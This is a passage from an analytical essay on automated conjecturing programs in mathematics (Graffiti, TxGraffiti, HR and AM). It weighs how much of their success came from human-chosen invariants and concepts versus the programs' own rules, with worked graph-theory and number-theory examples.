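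### Larson's explanation of Graffiti's success

Larson argues that the invariants mattered most. He starts by defining a research conjecture as a new statement that bears on questions mathematicians already have. A new bound on a quantity they are trying to bound would count. The statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 would not count if a program produced it today, because the conjecture is old. Larson prefers this definition to one based on publication or on what people find interesting, since both depend on psychology and on how the profession works. He treats being a research conjecture as a matter of degree, because some answers would advance more questions than others.

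This definition settles part of the argument in advance. Because it requires a statement to bear on existing questions, a program whose vocabulary is unrelated to them will almost certainly fail, however good its rules are. It also excludes statements that start a new line of questions, at least when they first appear. Larson could reply that these drawbacks are acceptable in a standard that people can apply without arguing about taste. But someone who judges a program by a different standard need not accept his conclusion.

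Larson also writes that mathematicians wanted bounds for many of Graffiti's invariants, and DeLaVina's reruns support him. In her run with 19 invariants, all six conjectures she judged interesting involve the independence number or the bipartite number, which are worth bounding because they are hard to compute. However, she and Larson both worked with Fajtlowicz, so her judgment of what is interesting is not independent evidence about what other mathematicians want.

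Many other invariants in the program attracted no such interest. DeLaVina's lists include the frequency of a graph's least common degree and the average distance from the vertices that lie farthest from the rest. These could still be useful, because an odd but easily computed quantity may give a good bound on one that people care about, such as the independence number. Larson makes a similar point about the early versions, which had so many invariants of interest that almost any comparison was likely to bound one of them.

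The residue of a graph, which Fajtlowicz introduced, is a good example. It depends only on the degrees of the vertices. To compute it, one lists the degrees in decreasing order, deletes the largest, k, and subtracts 1 from each of the next k numbers. One then sorts the list and repeats these steps until only zeros remain. The residue is the number of zeros. For the path of four vertices, the degrees are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The first step leaves 1, 1 and 0 after sorting, and the second leaves two zeros. The residue is therefore 2, which is also the path's independence number. The two numbers also agree for the five-cycle, the star with four outer vertices and the complete graph on four vertices.

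Graffiti conjectured that a graph's residue never exceeds its independence number. Favaron, Mahéo and Saclé proved this in 1991, and others later proved it independently. People wanted lower bounds on the independence number, though nobody had wanted bounds on the residue, and the residue is a lower bound that is easy to compute.

The most important step in Larson's argument is his doubt that a program with only new invariants could interest mathematicians. The residue does not refute him, because it became interesting through its connection to an old target. The harmonic index is a better test. It is the sum, over all edges, of 2/(a + b), where a and b are the degrees of the edge's two ends. Davila, Brimkov and Pepper (2025) report in *In Reverie Together* that Fajtlowicz introduced it through Graffiti in 1987. Chemists later became interested in it because it correlates with how branched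 a molecule is and with the energy of some electrons in certain hydrocarbons. In 2023, TxGraffiti conjectured that the harmonic index is an upper bound on another invariant, the size of the smallest matching to which no edge can be added.

So a new invariant can attract interest later, for reasons nobody had in mind when it was introduced. This weakens Larson's premise if the premise means that conjectures about new invariants will never matter, but he does not claim that. He writes that success by a program working alone cannot be ruled out but should not be expected. The example is also not a success for the program, because a person invented the harmonic index and other people found the use for it.

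A direct test would run Graffiti with only unwanted invariants and ask mathematicians to judge the results alongside those of an ordinary run. Neither Larson nor DeLaVina reports such an experiment. Larson's explanation fits Graffiti's history well, but it rests partly on what he finds hard to imagine.

### What the rules contributed

Larson does not give Fajtlowicz's reasons for rejecting this explanation. DeLaVina describes Fajtlowicz's main interest as understanding what makes a good conjecture. Someone with that aim would care a great deal whether Graffiti's good conjectures came from its rules or from its list of invariants.

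The best evidence that the rules mattered is the output of programs whose rules were too weak. Forever, Whatever and the first version of Graffiti had the same kind of invariants, and all three produced far more statements than anyone could use. In the bipartite-number session, which had a similar vocabulary and a much larger range of formulas, the Dalmatian rule and the minimum touch number produced a list short enough to circulate in full. The comparisons were not controlled, since the databases and targets also differed. But Larson's explanation does not account for why Forever produced hundreds of conjectures in an hour and Graffiti.pc only 16 in three days. Elsewhere in his survey he does credit the rules, calling the Principle of the Strongest Conjecture extremely fruitful.

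The rules also worked in other subjects. Larson cites this as evidence against Lenat, who had argued that a program needs special rules for each field in which it makes conjectures. Larson's count of four rules is slightly low. DeLaVina found others in the code, including the minimum touch number and a rule that rejected a statement about one class of graphs if it also held for too large a share of a wider class. The user set the threshold for both. These additional rules were also general, so they don't support Lenat's claim.

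Geometry provides a partial test of Larson's explanation, because the program's rules stayed the same while people supplied new objects and invariants. In 1990, DeLaVina, Fajtlowicz and Timor Sever wrote code that produced polygons and computed their invariants. By the summer, the existing program was making conjectures about polygons, and about twenty went into *Written on the Wall*. DeLaVina cites dozens of papers about the graph conjectures but none about the geometry conjectures. Larson's explanation would predict this, but the geometry project was also short and produced fewer conjectures.

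Graffiti had better results in chemistry. One of its conjectures about fullerenes, which are molecules of carbon atoms arranged in a closed cage, led Fajtlowicz and Larson to the surprising discovery that stable fullerenes tend to have small independence numbers. Larson calls this the best known predictor of their stability. Chemists already wanted to predict stability, and graph theorists had long studied the independence number. Graffiti helped to connect the two, but a person still had to give it the fullerenes and notice what the conjecture might mean.

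On this evidence, mathematicians wanted Graffiti's conjectures because of the invariants they involved, and the rules kept the conjectures few enough to read. The program probably needed both to be useful. People had only partly chosen the problems before Graffiti ran. Fajtlowicz had decided that the independence number was worth bounding, but not that it should be compared with average distance.

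### How TxGraffiti divides the choices

TxGraffiti, which Randy Davila has developed since 2016, makes the division easier to see because it separates the inputs from the search. *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) describes a stored table with a row for each graph and a column for each invariant or property. People choose the columns, and over several years they have also assembled the rows, which now number a few hundred. Davila favoured well-known extreme cases, standard counterexamples and graphs that came up while he and others worked on earlier conjectures, and did not try to make the rows a random sample.

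A user normally picks a target and a property, such as being regular, which means that every vertex has the same degree. The program can also work through every target in a list. People have fixed the form of the answer too. In the basic version, an upper bound on a target α must have the form mx + b, where x is one other invariant. The program chooses m and b so as to minimize

Σ (mxᵢ + b − αᵢ), subject to αᵢ ≤ mxᵢ + b for every stored graph i with the chosen property.

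It therefore looks for the line that lies on or above all the points and has the smallest total gap. It repeats this for every available invariant and property, ranks the resulting bounds by touch number, and removes most of those that are exact only for graphs already covered by a higher-ranked one.

Davila illustrates the method with a table of nine graphs, four of which are regular: the triangle, the four-cycle, the complete graph on four vertices, and a graph with two groups of four vertices, where each vertex is joined to every vertex in the other group. Their matching numbers are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and their independence numbers are 1, 2, 1 and 4. The best line has slope m = 1 and intercept b = 0, which gives the conjecture that the independence number of a regular graph is at most its matching number. The two numbers are equal for three of the four graphs.

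From its full table, TxGraffiti conjectured this simple relationship between two of the most familiar quantities in graph theory, and mathematicians have since proved it. There is a short proof. Suppose every vertex has r edges, and take any group of vertices from an independent set. All their edges lead outside the set, and no outside vertex can receive more than r of them, so the group has at least as many neighbours as members. By Hall's marriage theorem, one can then pair every vertex in the independent set with a different neighbour, and these pairs form a matching as large as the set.

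People also decide what the results should look like. The newer software can combine several invariants in one bound, but the website shows bounds with a single invariant by default, because experts often found the longer formulas less useful. The software also rejects coefficients that are too large or awkward. Davila has turned these judgments about readability into settings that the program now applies automatically.

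People still make other judgments after the run, such as recognizing that a conjecture is a special case of a more general result. For example, the program generated the conjecture that the total domination number of a connected graph with maximum degree at most 3 is at least 2/3 of its Randić index. The total domination number is the size of the smallest set that contains a neighbour of every vertex, and the Randić index is another sum over the edges. Davila suspected that the 3 in 2/3 was really the maximum degree, Δ, so he replaced 2/3 with 2/Δ and proved the result for all connected graphs with at least two vertices. The proof works because, in a graph with n vertices, a set containing a neighbour of every vertex must have at least n/Δ members, and the Randić index is at most n/2.

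It is sometimes hard to tell whether a person or the program was responsible for a conjecture's form. One of the earliest conjectures from TxGraffiti is that the independence number is at least (a + R)/Δ, where R is the residue and a is the annihilation number, another quantity computed from the degrees. In his paper on the system, Davila presents this as the result of adding a column for the independence number times Δ and then solving for the best bound. If so, the conjecture's form came from a person's choice of column. But Davila and colleagues write that the program generated it without optimization, in a session that ranked candidates only by touch number, and that it stood out partly because of the attention colleagues gave it.

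It was one of four open conjectures that they selected from hundreds in 2025. They chose these four because the conjectures had structural appeal, were exact in many cases, and had survived every attempt to prove or refute them. Two have since been settled. *An annihilation-number Caro-Wei bound* (2026) proves the inequality just described and gives an exception that the original statement missed. The exception is a single edge, for which all four quantities equal 1, so the conjecture would require an independent set of size 2.

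The other concerned zero forcing, a process on graphs in which a coloured vertex with exactly one uncoloured neighbour colours that neighbour. The zero forcing number is the smallest number of starting vertices that eventually colours the whole graph. In 2017, TxGraffiti generated the conjecture that this number is at most the independence number plus 1 for every connected graph with maximum degree at most 3, except the complete graph on four vertices. The conjecture had passed every test on the program's stored graphs, and people studied it for eight years, proving special cases in several papers, without ruling it out. Fischer (2026) then disproved it in *A counterexample to the zero forcing versus independence conjecture* with a graph that has 24 vertices, an independence number of 9 and a zero forcing number of 11.

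Davila and colleagues describe human insight as "the driving force" of the project. They write that mathematicians shaped the criteria TxGraffiti uses to identify relevant statements and checked its results. Yet in the same paper, Davila argues that the whole cycle could and should eventually run without people. He proposes one program to make conjectures, another to prove them and a third to look for counterexamples.

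Parts of this already exist. For each available property, the Optimist, a successor to TxGraffiti, goes through pairs of invariants and looks for bounds that are exact for as many graphs as possible. It updates its conjectures when it receives a counterexample. Davila designed it to work with a partner called the Pessimist, which could be a person or a program. The program version searches for counterexamples by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, according to TxGraffiti's *History*.

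AI tools are also helping to settle older conjectures. DeLaVina's bipartite-number conjectures went into *Written on the Wall II*, an online list of Graffiti.pc's output. *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026) refutes another conjecture on that list with help from OpenAI Codex, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves three more. All four conjectures were in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of statements written for Lean, so people had already selected them as problems to solve.

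The Optimist still starts with graphs, invariants and known theorems that people supply. Davila's proposed cycle automates making, proving and refuting conjectures, but it has no program for choosing the invariants.

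## HR and programs that invent their own concepts

HR builds its own concepts, so it comes closer to choosing its own invariants than Graffiti or TxGraffiti does. This makes it the hardest case for the view that such programs succeed because people give them a well-chosen vocabulary.

### How HR makes a concept

HR stores each concept as a table with a definition attached. In number theory it often starts with whole numbers, their divisors and multiplication. The divisor table pairs each number with each of its divisors, so 4 has the rows (4, 1), (4, 2) and (4, 4). A production rule turns one or two tables into a new one. The "size" rule counts the rows for each number, which shows that 1 has one divisor, 2 and 3 have two, and 4 has three. The "split" rule keeps only the numbers with a chosen count. If the count is 2, the result is 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences*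 (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) describes how HR reaches the prime numbers in these two steps.

The same rules work on groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into one and obeys three axioms. The hours on a clock under addition are an example. HR can begin with the axioms alone. In *Managing Automatically Formed Mathematical Theories*, Colton, Torres and colleagues describe how HR first conjectures that no groups exist. MACE, a separate program that searches for small examples, refutes this with the group of one element. HR next conjectures that a group contains only its identity element (the one that leaves others unchanged), and MACE finds a group of two. HR builds its database of examples from these counterexamples to its own conjectures.

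People still influenced which concepts HR could reach. Colton and colleagues explain that HR rediscovers many well-known concepts because they derived its production rules by studying the concepts mathematicians use. They could increase these rediscoveries further by working out which starting concepts and rules a known concept required, then letting HR use only those. When they did this for the sum of a number's divisors, the first 14 sequences HR produced were all in the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, an online collection that Neil Sloane had built up over 35 years.

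The rules also missed some textbook concepts. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, took 20 definitions from a group theory textbook and found that HR had produced nine. Seven of the others needed better handling of subgroups, and four drew on other fields. Even so, HR's developers had to supply only eight general rules, compared with Graffiti's dozens of invariants, and they did not have to know in advance which concepts the rules would produce.

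### How HR ranks its concepts

One concept can often lead to about 20 new ones, and HR can combine any pair into another, so it cannot pursue them all. It builds on the concepts that score best. Colton and colleagues describe several measures:

- Parsimony is higher for a concept with a smaller table.
- The complexity score is higher for a concept that took fewer steps to construct.
- Novelty is higher if few other concepts sort the stored objects into the same classes.
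- Surprise applies to conjectures. When two concepts have identical tables, HR conjectures that their definitions are equivalent. It then counts the concepts used in constructing one but not both.
- Difficulty is the length of the proof found by Otter, a theorem-proving program.

A concept also gets credit for the average surprise and difficulty of the theorems in which it appears. HR rescales each measure to a 0-to-1 scale and takes their weighted sum. The user sets the weights before the run and does not intervene once it has started.

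A user can also supply a "gold standard", a classification that the desired concept should reproduce. HR then scores each concept on the proportion of pairs of objects it correctly puts together and the proportion it correctly separates. Users choose the weights in the formula to reflect what they want. Someone who wants many different concepts will give novelty a large weight. Someone with a gold standard will usually set novelty's weight to zero, because novelty rewards concepts for departing from classifications already found.

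HR gave a difficulty score of zero to any conjecture that neither Otter nor MACE could settle. Colton and colleagues acknowledged that these were probably the most difficult and interesting conjectures, but they chose zero because HR had few ways to make progress on them. This steered the program away from open questions, the ones mathematicians would most want to hear about.

They also tested whether the ranking helped by running HR in each of three fields for two hours with the ranking, two hours with an exhaustive search and two hours with random choices. The table gives the average proof length of the theorems, with their average surprise in brackets.

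| Field | Ranked | Exhaustive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 13.6 (1.7) | 12.2 (1.6) | 8.8 (2.1) |
| Quasigroups | 4.5 (1.5) | 3.6 (1.0) | 3.5 (2.0) |
| Robbins algebra | 28.1 (1.2) | 11.3 (0.9) | 14.8 (1.5) |

In every field, the ranked search found the theorems with the longest proofs, but random choice found more surprising ones, even though surprise made up three-eighths of the score that guided the ranked search. The researchers attribute this to the ranked search returning to a few concepts while random choice explores more of them. They also concluded that the results depended more on the axioms, which people had chosen, than on the search method. Each condition was run only once and no mathematicians judged the theorems, so the experiment shows that ranking led to longer proofs but not whether the theorems were more interesting.

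### A function that separates small groups

The researchers used a gold standard to look for a way of telling small groups apart. Two groups are isomorphic if one becomes the other when its elements are renamed. The target was a function that gives isomorphic groups the same value and all others different values, for groups of up to six elements. HR found

f(G) = the number of triples (a, b, c) in G with a∗b = c and b∗c = a.

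Colton and colleagues had not expected such a simple function to work, but it is easy to check. Substituting the first equation into the second gives b∗a∗b = a. If the order of combination doesn't matter, this holds exactly when b∗b is the identity, so f(G) is the size of the group times the number of such elements b. The cyclic group of four elements, which behaves like quarter turns of a square, has two such elements and scores 8. In the other four-element group, all four elements qualify, so it scores 16. The eight groups of up to six elements score 1, 4, 3, 8, 16, 5, 12 and 18.

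The function fails for groups of eight elements. The cyclic group of that size scores 8 × 2 = 16, the same as one of the groups of four. The two groups of eight in which the order of multiplication matters both score 40, so comparing only groups of equal size does not help. HR had solved the problem it was given, but a person had chosen that problem, and mathematicians already knew how to tell these groups apart.

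### Refactorable numbers and the encyclopedia

HR produced its best-known concept in a run without a gold standard, the first time Colton tried the program on number theory. He called the concept refactorable numbers, which are numbers divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), and 6 divides 12. The sequence begins 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36.

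Colton picked out the sequence before seeing its definition. He liked its mix of odd and even numbers, its reasonable number of terms below 100 and its lack of an obvious pattern. It was missing from the encyclopedia, and he took it to be new. Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper then told him that they had defined the same numbers in a 1990 paper and called them "tau numbers". Luca (2016) notes that Spiro had estimated in 1985 how common such numbers are.

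The encyclopedia had accepted eight of HR's sequences by the time of one early paper, 14 by a later count, and 17 by 2000. The researchers knew of only one that had been defined before, the refactorable numbers. They believed the others were new, but their literature search had missed Kennedy and Cooper's paper on the refactorable numbers, so their count of new sequences is an upper limit.

These sequences were a small selection from HR's output. Colton and colleagues would generate perhaps 500 sequences, remove those already in the encyclopedia and have HR list the rest from simplest to most complex. They read the definitions and chose a candidate. HR compared the candidate with the encyclopedia's sequences and reported possible relationships, for instance that every term of one sequence also appeared in another. If they could prove one, they would probably submit the sequence.

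In one ten-minute run, HR produced 233 sequences, of which 51 were already in the encyclopedia. Those 51 included 14 of the 120 sequences that the encyclopedia labels "core". The researchers rejected 45 of the 182 new sequences as finite or too specialized and considered the other 137 worth investigating. They took these results as evidence that HR generates the kinds of concepts that interest mathematicians. The 51 rediscoveries are stronger evidence than the 137 new sequences, because the researchers themselves judged the new ones, mainly by ruling out obvious failures.

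The comparison with the encyclopedia needed further filtering. For the numbers that have a square number of divisors, HR found 3,605 stored sequences that appeared to be contained in the new one. Requiring at least three shared terms reduced these to 390. Keeping only sequences labelled "nice" instead reduced the 3,605 to 34. The encyclopedia gives that label to sequences with some appealing quality, so this filter relied on other people's taste.

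The same label helped produce a result that the researchers considered perhaps their most attractive. HR had formed the sequence of numbers with a prime number of divisors, and they asked for "nice" sequences contained in it. The first answer led to the conjecture that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, so is the number of its divisors. For example, 16 has five divisors, and their sum is 31. The conjecture is true and has a short proof. If a number has two different prime factors, the sum of its divisors is a product of smaller sums, so a prime sum requires a power of a single prime p. The sum is then 1 + p + p² + …, with one term for each divisor. If the number of terms were composite, the terms could be grouped into equal blocks with a common factor, and the sum would not be prime.

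HR gave its users even more to sort through in algebra. Colton and colleagues report a two-hour session, starting from the axioms of group theory, that yielded 306 concepts and 3,017 conjectures, 2,941 of them proved. The software offered 23 ways to prune the list of concepts and 19 ways to sort it. Colton, Ramezani and Llano write in *The HR3 Discovery System* that most of the work of the second version, HR2, went into definitions nobody read and conjectures nobody would investigate. HR3 writes out a definition only when a user asks for it. On a small test dataset about animals, it formed 16,392 concepts in 18 seconds, while HR2 took 151 seconds to form 3,540, but searching faster does not reduce the amount users have to read.

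### Five standards of success

The refactorable numbers show how far standards of success can diverge.

| Standard | Refactorable numbers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| New to the program | Met: nobody gave HR the concept | What the program started with |
| New to the literature | Not met: Spiro had studied them by 1985 | How thoroughly someone searches |
| Accepted by an encyclopedia | Met, with the label "nice" | An editor's view of what is interesting |
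| Published on by others | Met, both before and after HR | What other researchers choose to study |
| Bears on an open question | Not shown | The questions mathematicians already have |

A concept can fail a seemingly basic standard and still meet a stricter one. Colton argued that the 1990 paper helped his case, because it showed that mathematicians had found the same concept worth studying. This is reasonable evidence that HR can arrive at interesting concepts, but little evidence of how often it does. Acceptance by the encyclopedia is weaker evidence. Sloane required a sequence to be infinite, well defined and interesting, but the encyclopedia already held about 54,000 sequences, and it accepted all those the researchers selected and submitted.

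Larson applies only the last standard. He takes three statements as representative of HR's output: that the function above separates groups of up to six elements, that no perfect number is refactorable, and that every refactorable number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8. He accepts that they are new, but points out that HR's developers neither claim that any of them would advance an existing question nor report trying to aim HR at an open problem. So none of the three is clearly a research conjecture.

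The statement about perfect numbers comes closest. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and nobody knew whether an odd one existed. If one does, its divisors are all odd and add up to twice the number, which is even, so it has an even number of divisors. An even number cannot divide an odd one, so the perfect number is not refactorable. This short argument does not help decide whether odd perfect numbers exist, so Larson's verdict holds for this example.

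Larson's general doubt about programs working alone is less secure. He thought such a program was unlikely to rediscover the concepts in our existing problems, which it would have to do first. HR did part of this by rediscovering 14 core sequences in ten minutes, although the rules it used came from studying existing mathematics.

Colton argues in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that a concept can matter more than the theorem it was invented for. His example is Évariste Galois, who introduced groups while showing that some polynomial equations have no general solution by formula. Groups eventually became more important than that result because they turned up in so many other fields. Colton agrees that defining a new concept in number theory is easy, and that few people would count it as a discovery unless it had interesting provable properties or a use in earlier work.

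Galois needed groups for a problem people already cared about, so his work would also have met Larson's standard. The example shows that a concept can become valuable beyond its original purpose. It doesn't show how to recognize which, if any, of HR's 306 concepts about groups will become valuable when they were invented without a purpose.

Colton describes using some of HR's later results as extra constraints to speed up searches for certain algebraic structures. A quasigroup is a multiplication table in which every element appears once in each row and once in each column. A QG3 quasigroup also obeys the law (a∗b)∗(b∗a) = a. HR conjectured and proved that in such a table a∗b and b∗a are equal only when a and b are the same. If both equalled c, the law would give c∗c = a, and exchanging a and b would give c∗c = b, so a and b must be the same.

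The proof is almost immediate, but the result is useful because a program filling in the table can abandon an attempt as soon as a∗b and b∗a have the same entry. This result comes closer to Larson's standard than his own three examples do, because people already wanted to find such tables. They had also given HR the problem to work on.

### Assigning credit one result at a time

A total count of the conjectures associated with a program can include some that people made. AutoGraphiX, which Gilles Caporossi and Pierre Hansen developed for graph theory, is the clearest example. It searches for graphs that maximize or minimize an invariant. By Larson's count, their papers contain roughly 50 conjectures connected with the program, of which it produced perhaps 12 automatically. The second figure is an estimate because in most cases the papers do not make clear whether the program or a person made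 the conjecture.

People formed some of the conjectures by looking at the program's results. Caporossi, Hansen and their collaborators used it to find graphs with the smallest possible energy, a quantity computed from a graph's eigenvalues. They plotted the energies and saw patterns that suggested, for instance, that a graph with m edges always has energy of at least 2√m.

In another case the program supplied the relation too. The subject was a class of trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. Colton reports that it received the values of 15 invariants and found

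2α − m − n₁ + 2r − D = 0,

where α is the independence number, m the number of edges, n₁ the number of vertices with only one edge, r the radius and D here the diameter. For a path of four vertices, this gives 4 − 3 − 2 + 4 − 3 = 0. The method solves for every linear relation that fits the stored values, so nobody had to guess the formula. People had still chosen the trees and the invariants, and Caporossi and Hansen proved the result.

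One program can strengthen another's conjecture. Graffiti had conjectured that a connected graph's radius is at most its Randić index plus 1. AutoGraphiX searched for the graphs that come closest to breaking this bound and found that they were paths. It then used the known formulas for paths to obtain a stronger conjecture, that the Randić index plus 1 always exceeds the radius by at least about 0.91. Larson reports that AutoGraphiX strengthened six other Graffiti conjectures in the same way.

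HR and people also share the credit for the work on refactorable numbers. HR produced the concept and, by comparing it with the encyclopedia, the conjecture about remainders on division by 8. Colton found that all odd refactorable numbers are squares. He also conjectured that there are always at least half as many refactorable numbers as primes up to any limit, and that no three consecutive numbers are all refactorable. *Tau Numbers* (Zelinsky, 2002) proved the first conjecture for all sufficiently large limits, and MathWorld credits Zelinsky with proving the second.

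The follow-up research therefore addressed questions a person had asked about HR's concept. One of them already had an answer for large limits. Spiro's estimate, as given in OEIS's *Refactorable numbers*, is that there are roughly x/(√(log x) · log log x) refactorable numbers up to x, compared with roughly x/log x primes, so refactorable numbers eventually outnumber primes by more than any fixed factor. Colton could not have seen this from his tables, because up to a million there are only 44,705 refactorable numbers and 78,498 primes.

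## AM and the attempt to find what made it succeed

Dividing the credit for a result shows who contributed to it, but not which parts of the program it depended on. Finding that out requires changing the program and running it again, as Lenat did with AM in 1976. Some of his changes slowed AM down without affecting which mathematics it reached, but deleting a single concept stopped it from reaching numbers.

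### How AM chose its next task

AM started with 115 concepts, including sets, lists, equality, union and composition. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, describes each concept as a record with 25 slots for such things as its definition, its examples and conjectures about it. Most slots started empty. AM did nothing but fill in and check slots, creating new concepts along the way. It could not prove anything, so it judged conjectures by examples alone.

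AM took each task from the top of a ranked list called the agenda. The tasks, such as "fill in examples of sets", came from heuristics, rules of thumb that Lenat had written. He put their number at 250, while Colton and colleagues count 242. Some rules filled in or checked a slot, some suggested tasks, and some judged how interesting a concept was. One rule suggested weakening a test when ten times as many things failed it as passed it.

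A rule that proposed a task also attached reasons to it, each with a numerical rating. AM combined the ratings and the number of reasons into a priority, which determined the task's place on the agenda and how much computing time it got. Each concept also had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which affected the priority of tasks that involved it. Lenat set the worths of the 115 initial concepts himself, from 100 to 600, and AM adjusted them later.

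In a typical run, AM carried out about 200 tasks in about an hour of computing, as Lenat reports in *Results* (1976), a chapter of his thesis. AM ended with about 300 concepts. Lenat, the only person to judge the new ones, estimated that 25 were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers.

### The route to prime numbers

AM started with no concept of number. In the run that Lenat lists task by task, it looked for pairs of equal structures and had great difficulty finding any, so it tried weakening its definition of equality. In Lisp, the language Lenat used, two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal too. Without the comparison of first elements, the definition only requires the lists to have the same length. AM formed this concept, along with some useless variants and a test that compared only the first elements.

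An operation called Canonize then searched for a standard form that would make any two collections of the same size equal. It found that replacing every element with the symbol T did this, so any collection of three things became (T T T). Lenat named these collections "Numbers". AM's existing operations on collections now gave arithmetic, since pooling two Numbers is addition, and replacing every T in one with a copy of the other, then pooling the results, is multiplication.

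AM inverted multiplication to get the ways of writing a number as a product, then collected the factors to get the number's divisors. While checking examples of divisors, it defined the sets of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one divisor, and lowered the worth of both concepts. It found many numbers with two divisors, which are the primes, but at first found no pattern in them.

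AM found that the numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, and that their square roots all had two divisors. For example, 49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, and 7 is prime. AM raised the worth it assigned to these concepts and then conjectured that every number has exactly one factorization into primes. It also conjectured that a product is a square only if the factors are squares, which is false because 2 × 8 = 16.

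AM created the four sets together and chose among them by whether it could find examples and whether the examples shared an unusual property. No rule in this sequence favoured primes as such.

### Changing the scores and the agenda

Most of Lenat's experiments interfered with the worths or with the choice of the next task.

| Change | Time AM took to reach each major discovery |
|---|---|
| All worths start at 200 | About 3 times as long, with a delay that shrank during the run |
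| The worths of the 115 initial concepts stay at 200 | The delay still shrank |
| All worths, including those of new concepts, stay at 200 | About 5 times as long, with a delay that grew |
| AM picks at random from the top 20 tasks | About 3 times as long |
| AM alternates between the top task and a random one | Less than twice as long |
| AM picks at random from the whole agenda, never drops a task, and all worths start at 200 | At least 100 times as long |
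| AM ranks tasks only by how many reasons they have | Lenat gives no figure |

The numbers are rough. Lenat's working notes, *EXPERIMENTS with AM* (1976), report that choosing randomly among the top tasks slowed AM by a factor of about 7, not 3. He also wrote in his thesis that AM was too ad hoc for numerical results to mean much.

The worths Lenat first assigned to concepts had little effect on what AM found. When every concept started with a worth of 200, AM made the same major discoveries in the same order, and missed the same ones. It wandered between discoveries, but it followed a productive line as usual once it had started on one, because specific reasons for a task outweighed the worths. Many concepts ended the run with nearly their usual final worths. Lenat had also misjudged at least one starting worth. He rated equality below an operation for deleting elements from structures,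 although the route to numbers began with equality.

Holding every concept's worth at 200 did more damage, because AM could no longer record that a concept had turned out well. It developed one idea for a while and then jumped to something unrelated. The worth scores therefore mattered mainly as a record of what AM had already found.

Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks removed less of AM's selection than it appears to. AM still gave low-priority tasks less computing time, so it got through the poor ones quickly. It also normally dropped tasks whose priority fell below a threshold, which kept the agenda to about 20 tasks on average, according to Lenat's notes, though Colton and colleagues say it could reach 4,000. The experiment therefore changed the order in which AM ran its tasks but not the rule for which tasks it kept.

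Once Lenat removed that rule, the agenda grew to about 500 tasks and AM mostly created useless concepts. A task picked at random from 500 has a 1 in 25 chance of being among the best 20. If nearly all the good tasks were among those 20, this alone would turn a threefold delay into a 75-fold one, which is close to Lenat's estimate. AM's priorities may therefore have been good for separating a few promising tasks from the rest, but of little use for ranking those few.

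This experiment has two weaknesses. It changed three things at once, and the hundredfold delay is probably an extrapolation. A delay that large would have made a one-hour run last a hundred hours, and Lenat used about 500 hours of computing on the whole project.

In the experiment with reasons, AM ranked tasks by how many reasons they had and ignored the reasons' ratings, so a task with four weak reasons came before a task with one strong reason. Lenat had expected this to make little difference, but incidental details of how he had coded the rules began to influence which tasks AM chose. It never chose some kinds of task, such as checking the examples of a concept, because they rarely had more than two reasons. AM had defined the numbers with two divisors during a task of this kind.

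The ratings therefore determined much of the selection, more than the worths did. They came from small formulas that Lenat had written into the heuristics. He did not try randomizing only the ratings, so nobody knows how carefully he had to choose them.

### Removing equality and adding geometry

Lenat also ran AM without the concept of equality. It never rediscovered equality or reached numbers, and instead produced many boring results about kinds of data structure. AM still had all its heuristics, but none of them produced anything interesting from the 114 remaining concepts.

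The step from collections to numbers was fragile in another way. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) examined and partly rebuilt AM, and found that Canonize had worked only once, when it made this step. Canonize could recognize only a few predetermined kinds of difference between lists, and could do nothing further with the resulting concept. Haase also argues that AM had only a set of collections of Ts with useful properties, and that Lenat supplied the connection to cardinality when he named them "Numbers".

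Once AM had reached numbers, it depended less on any single route to later concepts. Lenat reports in *Evaluating AM* (1978) that it reached multiplication in four ways and primes in more than one. When he added the Cartesian product (the set of all pairs with one element from each of two sets), AM found multiplication by that route first and then spent more time on it. He expected removing a concept less central than equality to do less harm, but he reported no other removals.

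The geometry experiment tested whether the general rules would work on new material. Lenat added about twenty concepts, including points, lines, angles and triangles, with little more than their definitions and no new heuristics. The work took him about 20 hours. AM found examples of all the new concepts and derived congruent and similar triangles. It also kept rediscovering a relation that Lenat called "timberline", which holds between two triangles if they share an angle and the sides opposite that angle are parallel.

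AM also applied Goldbach's conjecture to angles, finding that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees. Lenat counted this as one of AM's two entirely new ideas, but conceded that it was "esoteric at best".

The experiment is fair evidence that the rules were not specific to sets and numbers. However, Lenat had again supplied AM with a concept it needed, equality, by including equality of points, lines, angles and triangles among the new concepts. By his account, AM's main advances in geometry were generalizations of these, just as its route to numbers had begun by weakening equality of lists.

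### What the user and the author supplied

Lenat writes that AM received no help from the user in its best run, and that all the discoveries he describes came from unguided runs. But his task list for the best run shows that the user gave AM methods for computing square roots, factorizations and divisors, because its own were too slow or missing. The user also named several of AM's concepts, including doubling, squaring and halving.

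Naming could matter because, as Colton and colleagues explain, a user told AM that a concept was interesting by naming it. Many of the heuristics then spread that interest to related concepts. Of the 43 rules for judging a concept's interest, 33 only passed on interest from elsewhere. One of them made a concept interesting if it was closely related to a very interesting one. AM did almost as well when all its initial worth scores were equal, so the scores Lenat chose were probably not the main source of this interest. The other possible sources are the remaining ten rules and the user's names, but Lenat did not report a run with naming switched off.

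Deliberately guiding AM had limited effects. Lenat could make it two or three times faster by steering it along a line he knew would succeed. When a user told it that sets were more interesting than numbers, it stayed with elementary facts about finite sets and never reached infinite sets.

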